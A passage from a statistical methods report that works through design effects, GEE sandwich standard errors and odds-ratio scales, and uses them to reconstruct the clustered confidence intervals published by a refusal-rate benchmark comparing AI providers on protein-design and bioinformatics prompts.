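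The formula changes slightly for benchmarks because the same models answer every prompt. A strict model raises its group's refusal rate by about the same amount on every prompt, so it doesn't make the difference between groups vary from prompt to prompt. But its strictness adds to σ², the total variance that the independence formula uses. If ρ(prompt) and ρ(model) are the correlations between two responses that share only a prompt or only a model, the first term in the design effect becomes 1 − ρ(prompt) − ρ(model). When models differ a lot, the prompt-clustered interval can therefore be clearly narrower than the independence interval, because it leaves those differences out.

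A single model's unusual reaction to a prompt counts as effect variation. If one of a company's four models refuses a prompt that the other three answer, the company's refusal rate on that prompt rises by 25 percentage points. With small groups of models, τ² will therefore rarely be zero, even if the companies' policies differ in the same way on every task.

The second feature is the use of odds ratios. The derivation concerns differences in refusal rates, and the same odds ratio can produce very different gaps between rates. An odds ratio of 20 raises a refusal rate of 1% to 17%, one of 10% to 69%, and one of 50% to 95%, which are gaps of 16, 59 and 45 percentage points. If the regression can't tell such prompts apart, their differences in difficulty cancel only partly, and the remainder widens the prompt-clustered interval just as real variation in the effect would.

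### Predictions for a benchmark

These formulas give predictions for any benchmark in which every model answers every prompt. The table compares each clustered interval with the one an analyst would get by treating all responses as independent.

| Comparison | Clustered by prompt | Clustered by model |
|---|---|---|
| Between providers | Slightly narrower, unless the difference varies by prompt | Much wider |
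| Between risk tiers | Wider | Slightly narrower, unless the difference varies by model |
| Between system prompts | Slightly narrower, unless the difference varies by prompt | Slightly narrower, unless the difference varies by model |

To illustrate the sizes, suppose that 20 models in a benchmark, five of them from one company, each answer 100 prompts once. The correlation is 0.2 between two responses from the same model and 0.1 between two responses to the same prompt. The variance of a response is 0.2, which corresponds to a refusal rate of about 28%.

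For the company comparison, each model is a cluster of 100 responses, all in the same group. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the model-clustered interval is about 4.6 times as wide as the independence interval.

Each prompt is a cluster of 20 responses, a quarter of them from the company. If the difference between the company and the rest were the same on every prompt, the design effect would be 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the interval would be 16% narrower than under independence. Now let the difference vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so that τ² is 0.04. This adds

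20 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.04/0.2 = 0.75

The design effect rises to 1.45, and the prompt-clustered interval becomes 20% wider than the independence interval. The model-clustered interval is still 3.8 times as wide as the prompt-clustered one, down from 5.4 times without effect variation across prompts.

With 100 prompts, the 2,000 responses are equivalent to about 96 independent ones when clustered by model. Doubling the number of prompts raises this only to 98, because the limit is 20/0.2 = 100, but it halves the prompt-clustered variance. A benchmark with very many prompts and few models should therefore have a prompt-clustered interval of almost zero width and a model-clustered interval that is still wide.

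Repeated answers to the same prompts increase m and the design effect without widening the clustered interval. The design effect grows because it is measured relative to the independence standard error, which shrinks with every new response. The part of the variance that comes from effect variation stays at τ²/J, so another answer to an existing prompt improves the precision of the comparison less than an answer to a new prompt.

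For risk tiers, prompts and models swap roles, but the design effects take new values because the clusters differ in size. Suppose that half of the 100 prompts are benign and half are borderline. Each prompt is then a cluster of 20 responses within one tier, so clustering by prompt gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 and an interval 1.7 times as wide as under independence. Each model is a cluster of 100 responses, half from each tier. If all models reacted equally to the higher tier, clustering by model would give a design effect of 0.7. If their reactions varied with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that variation would add 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04/0.2 = 5, for a total of 5.7 and an interval 2.4 times as wide as under independence. Clustering by model would then give the wider interval, although an analyst who checked only whether the tier is constant within each cluster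 would have expected clustering by prompt to do so.

The model-clustered interval for providers is therefore the safest to predict, because it depends mainly on the number of prompts, the number of repeats and one correlation. Predictions for clusters that contain both groups also need τ², which benchmarks seldom report. However, an analyst can rearrange the formula and use a published interval to estimate how much the effect varies. If clustering by prompt makes a provider interval wider than the independence interval, the difference between providers must vary from prompt to prompt, at least on the regression's scale.

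## Fitting the odds ratio with estimating equations

An analyst can use design-effect formulas to predict the width of an interval before fitting a regression. Computing the interval requires an estimate of the odds ratio and a standard error that allows for clustering, and generalised estimating equations (GEE) provide both. Liang and Zeger (1986) developed GEE in *Longitudinal data analysis using generalized linear models* for studies that measure the same people repeatedly, with each person as a cluster. In a benchmark, the cluster is a prompt or a model.

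### The equation and the sandwich

The estimates are the coefficients that satisfy

Σᵢ Dᵢᵀ Vᵢ⁻¹ (Yᵢ − μᵢ) = 0

where the sum runs over the clusters, numbered i, and

- Yᵢ lists the outcomes in cluster i, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else;
- μᵢ lists the refusal probabilities that the regression predicts, so that Yᵢ − μᵢ contains the residuals;
- Dᵢ records how much each predicted probability changes when each coefficient changes slightly (the T turns its columns into rows);
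- Vᵢ is the analyst's assumption about the variances and covariances of the outcomes.

The last item has two ingredients:

Vᵢ = Aᵢ^½ R Aᵢ^½

Aᵢ contains the variance of each outcome, μ(1 − μ), and R is the working correlation, an assumed pattern of correlation within a cluster. An independence working correlation sets the correlation between different responses to zero, while an exchangeable one gives every pair of responses in a cluster the same correlation. The software estimates this shared correlation from the residuals, updates the coefficients, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

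The working correlation is often wrong, so the standard error comes from the residuals instead. Writing rᵢ for the residuals Yᵢ − μᵢ, the estimated variance of the coefficients is

B⁻¹ M B⁻¹, where B = Σᵢ Dᵢᵀ Vᵢ⁻¹ Dᵢ and M = Σᵢ Dᵢᵀ Vᵢ⁻¹ rᵢ rᵢᵀ Vᵢ⁻¹ Dᵢ

Statisticians call this a sandwich because M lies between two copies of B⁻¹. M contains the products of all pairs of residuals from the same cluster, and no others. Cameron and Miller point out that the products from one cluster estimate that cluster's covariances very poorly, and that the method works only because it averages over many clusters.

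Liang and Zeger proved that, as the number of clusters grows, the coefficients and the sandwich variance approach their true values even if the working correlation is wrong. The proof requires that clusters are independent, that responses are missing completely at random, and that the regression's formula for the average outcome is correct. RefusalBench lost only six responses, so missing data hardly matter. But because prompts and models are crossed, the clusters are not independent whether we cluster by prompt or by model. The regression's formula is also doubtful, because the odds ratio clearly differs between risk tiers.

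If the working correlation were correct, M would be close to B and the variance would simplify to B⁻¹. Some software reports this simpler version by default, including Stata's GEE command, where the analyst must request robust standard errors. With an independence working correlation, the default ignores clustering.

### A calculation by hand

Suppose two models from company X and two from other companies, Y1 and Y2, each answer three prompts once. A 1 in the table marks a refusal.

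| | X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Company X's models refused four times out of six and the others twice out of six. The odds of refusal are 2 and 0.5, so the odds ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.386. The regression has only a constant and a term for company X, so it predicts a refusal probability of 2/3 for every response from X and 1/3 for every other response.

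The outcome variance is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 in both groups. If all 12 responses were independent, the variance of the log odds ratio would be 1/(6 × 2/9) + 1/(6 × 2/9) = 1.5, and the standard error would be 1.22.

For this small regression, the sandwich formula reduces to a few steps. We reverse the signs of the residuals for Y1 and Y2, because their refusals lower the odds ratio. We then sum the residuals within each cluster, square each sum, add the squares and divide the total by (6 × 2/9)², or 16/9.

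| | X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 | **1/3** |
| Prompt 2 | 1/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 | **−2/3** |
| Prompt 3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | **1/3** |
| Sum | **1** | **−1** | **−1** | **1** | **0** |

Clustering by prompt uses the row sums. Their squares add up to 2/3, which gives a variance of 0.375. Clustering by model uses the column sums, whose squares add up to 4, for a variance of 2.25.

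| Clusters | Standard error | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (12 independent responses) | 1.22 | 4 | 0.36 to 44 |
| 3 prompts | 0.61 | 4 | 1.2 to 13 |
| 4 models | 1.50 | 4 | 0.21 to 76 |

The model-clustered interval is the widest because X1 and Y2 each have three residuals of the same sign, which add up. Within a prompt, residuals from the two groups partly cancel. The remainder in each row is twice the difference between that prompt's gap in refusal rates (1/2, 0 and 1/2) and the average gap of 1/3. The prompt-clustered standard error therefore measures how much the gap varies between prompts and does not reflect how much X1 differs from X2.

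The bottom right corner shows what would happen if the analyst put all 12 responses into a single cluster. The sum is zero, so the estimated variance would be zero too. The method can't learn from the data that everything is correlated with everything else, and the analyst has to assume that some groups are independent. (Three or four clusters are far too few for a real analysis, even with small-sample corrections.)

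### Why the odds ratio stays the same

In logistic regression, Dᵢ equals Aᵢ multiplied by the table of predictors, Xᵢ. With an independence working correlation, Vᵢ is just Aᵢ, the two cancel, and the estimating equation becomes

Σᵢ Xᵢᵀ (Yᵢ − μᵢ) = 0

This is a sum over all responses, so its value doesn't depend on how they are grouped. Ordinary logistic regression solves the same equation. GEE with independence therefore gives the same coefficients as ordinary logistic regression with clustered standard errors, and the choice of clusters affects only M.

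The estimating equation for the provider coefficient sets the total number of refusals predicted for Anthropic's models equal to the number observed.

*RefusalBench* reports odds ratios of 21.03 and 12.91 whether it clusters by prompt or by model, and treats this stability as evidence that the provider effect is robust. But if both fits use an independence working correlation, the odds ratios would match in any dataset. The matching numbers strongly suggest that both fits did use independence. In a rough fit to the tier percentages, the regression predicts that Anthropic's models refuse 63%, 84% and 90% of the time at the three tiers, against observed rates of 44%, 93% and 100%. The three residuals sum to zero, as independence requires. With an exchangeable working correlation, the estimating equations also include the residuals divided by their standard deviations. These sum to about 0.18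 (own calculation) rather than zero, so the coefficients would have had to change.

### What an exchangeable working correlation changes

An exchangeable working correlation can make the estimate more precise by giving responses different weights. When clusters differ in size, for instance, it gives less weight to each response in a large cluster, because each one adds less new information. When clusters are the same size, it often helps little. Liang and Zeger calculated that assuming independence was 99% as efficient as using the correct exchangeable structure when every person had ten observations, and 82% as efficient when the number varied from one to eight.

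The way the groups are distributed over clusters also matters. Yelland, Sullivan and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size calculations for randomised trials including both independent and paired data*, derived design effects for trials that include twins. Doctors can give both twins the same treatment, draw a treatment separately for each twin, or give them opposite treatments. If all participants are twins and ρ is the correlation within a pair, the design effects for a continuous outcome are:

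| Treatment of the two twins | Independence | Exchangeable | Counterpart in a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 + ρ | 1 + ρ | Providers, clustered by model |
| Drawn separately | 1 | 1 − ρ² | A system prompt drawn at random for each response |
| Opposite | 1 − ρ | 1 − ρ | Providers, clustered by prompt |

The choice of working correlation matters only when treatments are drawn separately for each member of a pair. Some pairs then receive the same treatment and others receive different ones, and an exchangeable structure weights the two kinds differently. With ρ = 0.8, the exchangeable structure reduces the design effect from 1 to 0.36, and simulations by Yelland and colleagues gave the same values. Provider comparisons in a complete benchmark correspond to the other two rows, so assuming independence loses little or no precision.

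For yes-or-no outcomes, the design effects stay the same when both twins receive the same treatment. When they receive opposite treatments, the gain in precision is slightly smaller if the two groups have different rates. At the refusal rates on RefusalBench's benign prompts, 43.8% and 12.9%, the design effect is 1 − 0.93ρ instead of 1 − ρ (own calculation).

Estimates of the correlation ρ can also be unreliable. In one simulated setting, only 1.5% of mothers had twins, so the data held little information about it. When the true correlation was 0.8, the estimate hit its upper limit of 0.9999 in about half the datasets. When twins received opposite treatments, the chance of detecting the effect was 63% instead of the predicted 94%. Yelland and colleagues also warn that an exchangeable structure may estimate the wrong quantity when outcomes depend on cluster size.

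A similar problem arises when the regression is too simple. RefusalBench's odds ratio is a compromise between tiers, so the working correlation affects how much each tier counts. Assuming independence at least makes the compromise easy to describe, because the fitted totals match the observed totals.

### Average and conditional odds ratios

GEE estimates a marginal odds ratio, which compares average refusal rates between groups. A random-intercept model, the simplest kind of mixed model, estimates a conditional odds ratio, which compares the groups while holding the separate term for each model or prompt constant.

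The conditional and marginal odds ratios can differ a lot even when both are correct and nothing biases the comparison. Suppose a benchmark has two prompts, and other companies' models refuse one 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time. Company X's models have nine times the odds of refusing each prompt, so they refuse 50% and 98.8% of the time. The conditional odds ratio is 9. Averaged over the two prompts, the refusal rates are 50% for other companies' models and 74.4% for Company X's, which gives a marginal odds ratio of only 2.9.

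If the added terms follow a normal distribution with variance σ² on the log-odds scale, a standard approximation is

marginal coefficient ≈ conditional coefficient / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

RefusalBench's mixed model estimates a variance of 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts, for a total of 3.55, so the divisor is √(1 + 0.346 × 3.55) ≈ 1.49. The published coefficient of 3.046 would then correspond to a conditional coefficient of about 4.55 and an odds ratio of about 94 (own calculation). This is a rough figure because the models' refusal rates bunch near 0% and 100%, a pattern that a normal distribution describes poorly.

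An odds ratio of 94 from the random-intercept model would compare an Anthropic model with another company's model on the same prompt, when both are equally strict relative to their group's average. The 21.03 compares the groups as a whole, so the larger number would not imply a stronger provider effect. Cameron and Miller stress that such coefficients aren't comparable, although the differences in predicted probability may be similar. Readers comparing 21 in one benchmark with 94 in another therefore need to know which kind of statistical model produced each number. The random-intercept model also depends more heavily on its assumptions, since its coefficient can be wrong if the random intercepts don't follow the assumed distribution.

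### Two scales for the intraclass correlation

To calculate the mixed-model ICC, one can think of each response as having a hidden score, with a refusal whenever the score exceeds zero. The score is the predicted log odds plus random noise from a logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. This number stands for the variance within clusters, so the ICC on the log-odds scale is

σ² / (σ² + 3.29)

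RefusalBench reports a variance between prompts of 0.405 on this scale, which gives an ICC of 0.405/3.695 ≈ 0.11. But its published ICC for prompts is 0.022, described there as a share of the variance in outcomes.

The figures can differ this much because the same change in log odds moves a probability near 0 or 1 much less than one near 50%. If half the prompts raise the log odds by 0.636, the square root of 0.405, and the other half lower them by the same amount, a model that would otherwise refuse 50% of the time has refusal rates of 65% and 35%, and the prompts account for 9.5% of the variance in its outcomes. For a model that would otherwise refuse 2% of the time, the rates are 3.7% and 1.1%, and the prompts account for 0.7% of the variance. Many of RefusalBench's models refuse almost nothing, and Anthropic's refuse almost everything at two of the three tiers, so a low ICC on the probability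 scale is plausible.

With an exchangeable working correlation, GEE estimates the ICC on the probability scale. In the hand calculation, the average product of two residuals from the same model is 1/18. Dividing this by the residual variance, 2/9, gives a correlation of 0.25. With three responses per model, the predicted design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, which equals the ratio of the two variances, 2.25/1.5.

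Even on the log-odds scale, variances depend on which other terms the statistical model includes. The prompt variance is 0.405 in one part of RefusalBench and 0.85 in the mixed model, which also has terms for the language models. Leaving those terms out divides coefficients by about √(1 + 0.346 × 2.70) = 1.39 and variances by the square of that. This would reduce 0.85 to 0.44, which may explain most of the difference.

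### When one group refuses everything

The odds ratio for the dual-use tier alone is infinite, but a regression coefficient becomes infinite only if it applies to that tier alone.

RefusalBench's main regression uses one provider coefficient for all three tiers. An infinite coefficient would predict that Anthropic's models always refuse, but about 600 of their responses outside the dual-use tier were not refusals. The coefficient for the dual-use tier is also finite, because other companies' models refused only 25% of those prompts, so the regression has a finite solution. However, it fits poorly, predicting that Anthropic's models refuse about 90% of dual-use prompts when they refused all of them.

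If an analyst lets the provider effect differ by tier, the coefficient for Anthropic at the dual-use tier has to fit that tier alone, and it can produce a predicted refusal rate of 100% only by growing without limit. The same thing happened in the authors' regression on Anthropic's benign-tier responses, which had a coefficient for each task type. All 60 responses to stability-optimisation prompts were refusals, and the authors correctly reported that coefficient as impossible to estimate. The main regression could estimate a coefficient for the same task because it included other companies' models, which often answered.

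Dropping the dual-use tier, as in the paper's second odds ratio, doesn't remove every such case. At the borderline tier, Anthropic's models refused everything in seven of the eight task types. A regression with a separate provider effect for each task type at that tier would have seven infinite coefficients.

Software doesn't always warn about this, and a sandwich standard error can hide it. Suppose that the program stops when the predicted refusal probability for N responses is 1 − δ, with δ tiny. The independence standard error of their log odds is about 1/√(Nδ), which is huge and alerts the analyst. In the sandwich, however, each of G equal clusters has residuals that sum to Nδ/G, and the standard error is

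√(G × (Nδ/G)²) / (Nδ) = 1/√G

The δ cancels, so for Anthropic's dual-use responses the standard error is 0.5 when clustering by model (four clusters) and 0.15 when clustering by prompt (47 clusters). The output would show an arbitrary, large coefficient beside an ordinary standard error.

Penalised regression keeps the estimates finite by discouraging extreme coefficients, but the estimates then depend partly on the penalty. For a tier where one group always refuses, reporting the refusal rates is simpler. At RefusalBench's dual-use tier, the rates are 100% and 25.2%, a gap of 74.8 percentage points.

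## Testing the predictions on RefusalBench

RefusalBench reports a refusal rate for every model at every risk tier. An analyst can use these rates to approximate both of the paper's standard errors and find which parts of the data make them large. The table lists the 18 models in the regression, with rates that include both direct and indirect refusals.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
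|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% |
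| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0% | 5.5% | 14.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
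| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The reconstructed standard errors, design effects and correlations below are this report's own calculations. They are approximate because the published rates are rounded and it is unclear from the paper exactly which responses count as refusals in its regression.

### The design effects behind the published intervals

The four Anthropic models refused 78.9% of the time on average and the other 14 refused 18.2%. That gives a crude odds ratio of 16.8, somewhat below the published 21.03 because it ignores tier and task type. If all responses were independent, the variance of each group's log odds would be 1 divided by n × p × (1 − p):

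Anthropic: 1/(2,820 × 0.789 × 0.211) = 0.00213

Others: 1/(9,870 × 0.182 × 0.818) = 0.00068

The sum is 0.00281, and its square root, the independence standard error, is 0.053. Dividing the published standard errors by it and squaring gives the design effects:

Clustered by prompt: (0.187/0.053)² ≈ 12

Clustered by model: (0.666/0.053)² ≈ 158

The published standard errors come from a regression with terms for tier and task type, so the crude 0.053 is a slightly low baseline. Adding tier terms raises the independence standard error to about 0.059, which lowers the design effects to about 10 and 125 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

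As the theory predicts, clustering by model makes the interval much wider. The theory also predicts that clustering by prompt will make the interval slightly narrower unless the difference between providers varies from prompt to prompt. Clustering by prompt instead makes it more than three times as wide, so either that variation is large or the theory is incomplete.

### Rebuilding the model-clustered standard error

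When models are the clusters, the sandwich formula depends on how far each model's refusal rate lies from its group's average. For a group of J models with equally many responses, the variance of the log odds is

Σ(model's rate − group's rate)² / [J × p(1 − p)]²

The four Anthropic models differ from their average by 12.0, −3.9, −3.9 and −4.3 percentage points. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0193, so the formula gives 0.0193/(4 × 0.1666)² = 0.043. For the other 14 models, the squares add up to 1.139, which gives 1.139/(14 × 0.1488)² = 0.262. The total variance is 0.306 and the standard error is 0.55, compared with the published 0.67. With an odds ratio of 21.03, a standard error of 0.55 would give an interval of about 7 to 62 instead of 5.70 to 77.55.

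About 86% of this variance comes from the other companies' models, and Kimi K2.6 alone accounts for 44%. RefusalBench checked that the direction of the effect stays the same when any single Anthropic model is removed. That is reassuring, but Anthropic's models contribute only a small part of the variance.

The crude calculation leaves out the tiers. Adding a term for each tier (but not for task type) changes the fitted refusal rates and gives the residuals different weights:

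| | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, observed | 43.8% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Anthropic, fitted | 62.4% | 84.1% | 90.1% |
| Others, observed | 12.2% | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Others, fitted | 6.9% | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Weight of an Anthropic residual | 0.488 | 0.801 | 0.889 |
| Weight of another company's residual | 0.512 | 0.199 | 0.111 |

The weights come from the outcome variances. In each tier, let A be 4 × p(1 − p) for Anthropic's fitted rate and B be 14 × p(1 − p) for the others'. An Anthropic residual then has weight B/(A + B) and any other residual has weight A/(A + B). The sum of AB/(A + B) over the tiers, 1.204, measures how much information the data hold about the provider coefficient. (Each model gave 235 responses per tier, so the independence standard error is 1/√(235 × 1.204) = 0.059.)

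For each model we add up the weighted residuals over the three tiers. Kimi K2.6, for example, gets

0.512 × (0.915 − 0.069) + 0.199 × (0.970 − 0.190) + 0.111 × (0.953 − 0.287) ≈ 0.66

The squares of these sums add up to 0.753 over the 18 models. Dividing by 1.204² gives a variance of 0.52 and a standard error of 0.72. The benign tier now matters more. The regression predicts that other companies' models refuse only 7% of benign prompts, but Kimi K2.6 refuses 92% and GPT-5.5 refuses 58%, so their residuals are very large.

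The published odds ratio of 0.67 lies between the crude 0.55 and the tier-adjusted 0.72. Repeating the adjusted calculation without the dual-use tier also gives 0.72, while the paper's interval implies 0.68. Both adjusted values are 7 or 8% higher than the paper's, and the missing task terms or a different definition of refusal could easily explain the difference.

### Why a single correlation gives the wrong width

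Kish's formula, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the quick way to predict a model-clustered interval. It works badly here. The correlation between two responses from the same model is about 0.03 in the Anthropic group and about 0.55 in the other group. The average over all 18 models is 0.43. With 705 responses per model, the predicted design effect is

1 + 704 × 0.43 ≈ 304

and the predicted standard error is 0.053 × √304, or about 0.92. The interval would run from about 3 to 129.

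The formula assumes that the correlation is the same in both groups. But the Anthropic group has only four models, so it supplies 76% of the variance under independence (0.00213 of 0.00281), and it is the group with hardly any correlation. Weighting the two correlations by each group's share of that variance gives

0.76 × 0.03 + 0.24 × 0.55 ≈ 0.15

The design effect is then about 109 and the standard error 0.55, as in the crude reconstruction.

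*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains why the weighting matters. In its version of the formula, ρ is the correlation between scores, which are residuals multiplied by the predictor. Residuals can be strongly correlated on average while scores are much less so, if the strong correlation occurs where the estimate is already precise, as it does among the 14 other models in RefusalBench.

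The Anthropic models other than Opus 4.7 behave very similarly. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had different outcomes in only six of 703 matched trials, three in each direction. Sonnet 4.6's refusal rates are within 0.6 percentage points of Opus 4.5's at every tier. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 trials where Opus 4.6 had not, and the opposite change occurred in one.

A configuration file in the project's code repository suggests a reason. It describes Anthropic's refusals as rejections by the company's interface, which return no text (VibeCodingScientist, 2026, *Add Claude Opus 4.8 (post-v1.1, rotated v1.3 council)*). If one filter screened requests for several models, their agreement would partly be the same decision recorded several times. The sandwich formula can't account for this because it treats the four models as independent clusters, so their agreement makes the estimate of Anthropic's refusal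 rate look precise.

Adding Opus 4.8, which refused 83% of the time on the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, moves the crude standard error only from 0.55 to 0.54.

### A second reconstruction, from the model variance

RefusalBench's mixed model offers another route to the same standard error. It estimates that models vary with a variance of 2.70 on the log-odds scale. With four models in one group and 14 in the other, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is

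√[2.70 × (1/4 + 1/14)] ≈ 0.93

This figure is for the conditional odds ratio. Dividing it by 1.49, the factor that converts conditional coefficients into marginal ones, gives about 0.62, which is close to the published 0.67. The calculation leaves out the much smaller contribution from prompts.

The agreement between the two reconstructions is less impressive than it looks, because the mixed model overstates the variation among Anthropic's models and understates it among the others, and these errors offset each other in the total. The mixed model assumes that Anthropic's models vary as much as everyone else's, so the four Anthropic models account for 78% of the variance because there are so few of them. In the crude reconstruction from the refusal rates, they account for 14%.

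The variance of 2.70 also looks low. Converting the overall refusal rates in the table to log odds gives a variance of about 0.4 among Anthropic's models and 7.8 among the 14 others, or 6.4 when pooled. Replacing 2.70 with 6.4 in the same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.77. The paper's model is Bayesian, so its priors may have pulled the variance down. Counting non-responsive answers as refusals would also reduce the variance, because it raises the rates of models that otherwise almost never refuse.

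The reconstructed standard errors therefore range from 0.55 to 0.77, far above the standard error of 0.05 to 0.06 under independence. The theory correctly predicts that the model-clustered interval is more than ten times as wide as the interval under independence, but it can't predict the width more precisely without knowing how the variation is divided between the two groups.

### The prompt ICC predicts the wrong width

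RefusalBench reports an ICC of 0.022 for prompts. Every prompt has the same mix of Anthropic and other responses, so if the provider gap were constant, the design effect would be 1 − 0.022 = 0.98. Also subtracting the correlation within models, about 0.43, lowers it to 0.55. Either way, clustering by prompt should have narrowed the interval.

An analyst might instead apply Kish's formula for nested groups to the 90 responses per prompt. This is a mistake, because provider varies within prompts, and it gives

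1 + 89 × 0.022 ≈ 3

That is in the right direction but far below 12. Reaching 12 with clusters of 90 would require a correlation between scores of about 0.13, roughly six times the reported ICC.

The narrowing does occur when the effect is the same in every cluster. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) gives an example with 40 clusters of ten observations and a correlation of 0.77 between errors in the same cluster. Clustering multiplies the variance by 7.94 (1 + 9 × 0.771) for a predictor that is constant within clusters and by 0.23 (1 − 0.771) for one that varies only within them. Vierron and Giraudeau's formula can't produce a design effect of 12 for a balanced comparison either, because it has no term for a group difference that changes from centre to centre.

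The simulation by Abadie and colleagues shows that the separate within-cluster correlations of residuals and treatment are not enough to predict the clustered standard error. Both were almost zero, but the product of residual and treatment had a within-cluster correlation of 0.5. With about 1,000 people per cluster, this gives a design effect of roughly 500 and a clustered standard error 22 times the ordinary one, close to the reported factor of 25.

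### How much the provider gap varies between prompts

Several results suggest that the gap varies in RefusalBench. The odds ratios for the separate tiers range from about 5 to infinity. On benign prompts alone, Anthropic's refusal rate ranges from 10% for structure prediction to 100% for stability optimisation. Other companies' models don't share this pattern. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of scripting prompts and 57% of structure-prediction prompts, whereas scripting was among the tasks that Anthropic's models refused least. DeepSeek R1's refusals were negatively correlated with those of all four Anthropic models.

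The published rates allow a more exact reconstruction. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the time at the benign tier, which corresponds to 36 of 47 prompts. The paper reports that 21 of these were new refusals and lists them by task type. That leaves 15 prompts that the earlier Opus versions already refused. Assuming that Sonnet 4.6 refused the same 15, which its rate of 32.3% supports, each benign prompt falls into one of three groups:

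| Task type | Refused by all four | Only by Opus 4.7 | By none | Implied refusal rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Protocol design | 1 | 1 | 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Bioinformatics scripting | 1 | 0 | 4 | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Binder design | 1 | 8 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| De novo protein design | 1 | 5 | 0 | 37.5% | 39.2% |
| Sequence design | 2 | 3 | 1 | 45.8% | 48.3% |
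| Enzyme design | 6 | 2 | 0 | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Stability optimisation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| All benign prompts | 15 | 21 | 11 | 43.1% | 43.8% |

The number of prompts per task type follows from the published rates and their confidence intervals. The first column gives the whole number of prompts that best fits each rate. These numbers add up to the required 15, and only scripting differs from its published rate by more than three percentage points, presumably because some of its prompts got mixed answers.

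In the other tiers, all four models refused every dual-use prompt and 42 of the 47 borderline prompts. Of the five borderline scripting prompts, Opus 4.7 added two refusals. Judging by the rates, all four models probably refused one of the others, and none refused the remaining two.

Overall, Anthropic's refusal rate was about 100% on 105 prompts, 25% on 23 and zero on 13. Its standard deviation across prompts is 37 percentage points, so two Anthropic responses to the same prompt have a correlation of about 0.82, or about 0.64 within the benign tier. The ICC of 0.022 is much lower because it averages over all pairs of responses to a prompt, and only 190 of the 4,005 pairs among 90 responses consist of two Anthropic responses.

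This suggests a simple check. If the 20 Anthropic responses to a prompt were all identical, they would count as one observation, and Anthropic's part of the variance would be 20 times as large:

√(20 × 0.00213 + 0.00068) ≈ 0.21

The published prompt-clustered standard error is 0.187. Using a correlation of 0.82 instead of 1 replaces the 20 with 1 + 19 × 0.82, or about 16.6, which lowers the calculated standard error to 0.19. The close match is partly luck, because this calculation treats other companies' responses as independent of each other and of Anthropic's.

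The formula for effect variation can be tested too. It gives the design effect as

(1 − ρ(prompt) − ρ(model)) + mq(1 − q)τ²/σ²

where m is 90, q is 4/18 and the average outcome variance σ² is about 0.153. The first part is 0.55, so a design effect of 12.4 requires

τ² = (12.4 − 0.55) × 0.153/15.6 ≈ 0.117

The provider gap would need a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points between prompts. We can estimate the actual figure by subtracting the other companies' average refusal rate at the relevant tier from Anthropic's rate on each prompt. These gaps have a standard deviation of 34 points. The formula was derived for differences in refusal rates rather than odds ratios, so the close agreement is again partly luck, but the gap clearly varies enough between prompts.

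### Rebuilding the prompt-clustered standard error

Neither check includes the regression's tier terms, which remove some of the variation between prompts. We can include them by using the fitted rates and weights from the model-clustered reconstruction. For each prompt, we add up the weighted Anthropic residuals and subtract the weighted residuals of the other companies' models. We then square the 141 results, sum the squares and divide by 283², where 283 is the information in all responses (235 × 1.204).

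| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit of the single odds ratio between tiers | 977 | 40% |
| Anthropic's rates on different benign prompts | 722 | 30% |
| Anthropic's rates on different borderline prompts | 735 | 30% |
| Total | 2,434 | 100% |

The variance is 2,434/283² ≈ 0.0304, so the standard error is 0.174, compared with the published 0.187. Without the dual-use tier, the same calculation gives 0.196, compared with 0.208. Both reconstructions are about 6–7% too low. They omit the task terms and the differences between prompts within a tier in how often other companies' models refused them.

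| Tiers | Clusters | Rebuilt standard error | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Prompts | 0.174 | 0.187 |
| All three | Models | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Benign and borderline | Prompts | 0.196 | 0.208 |
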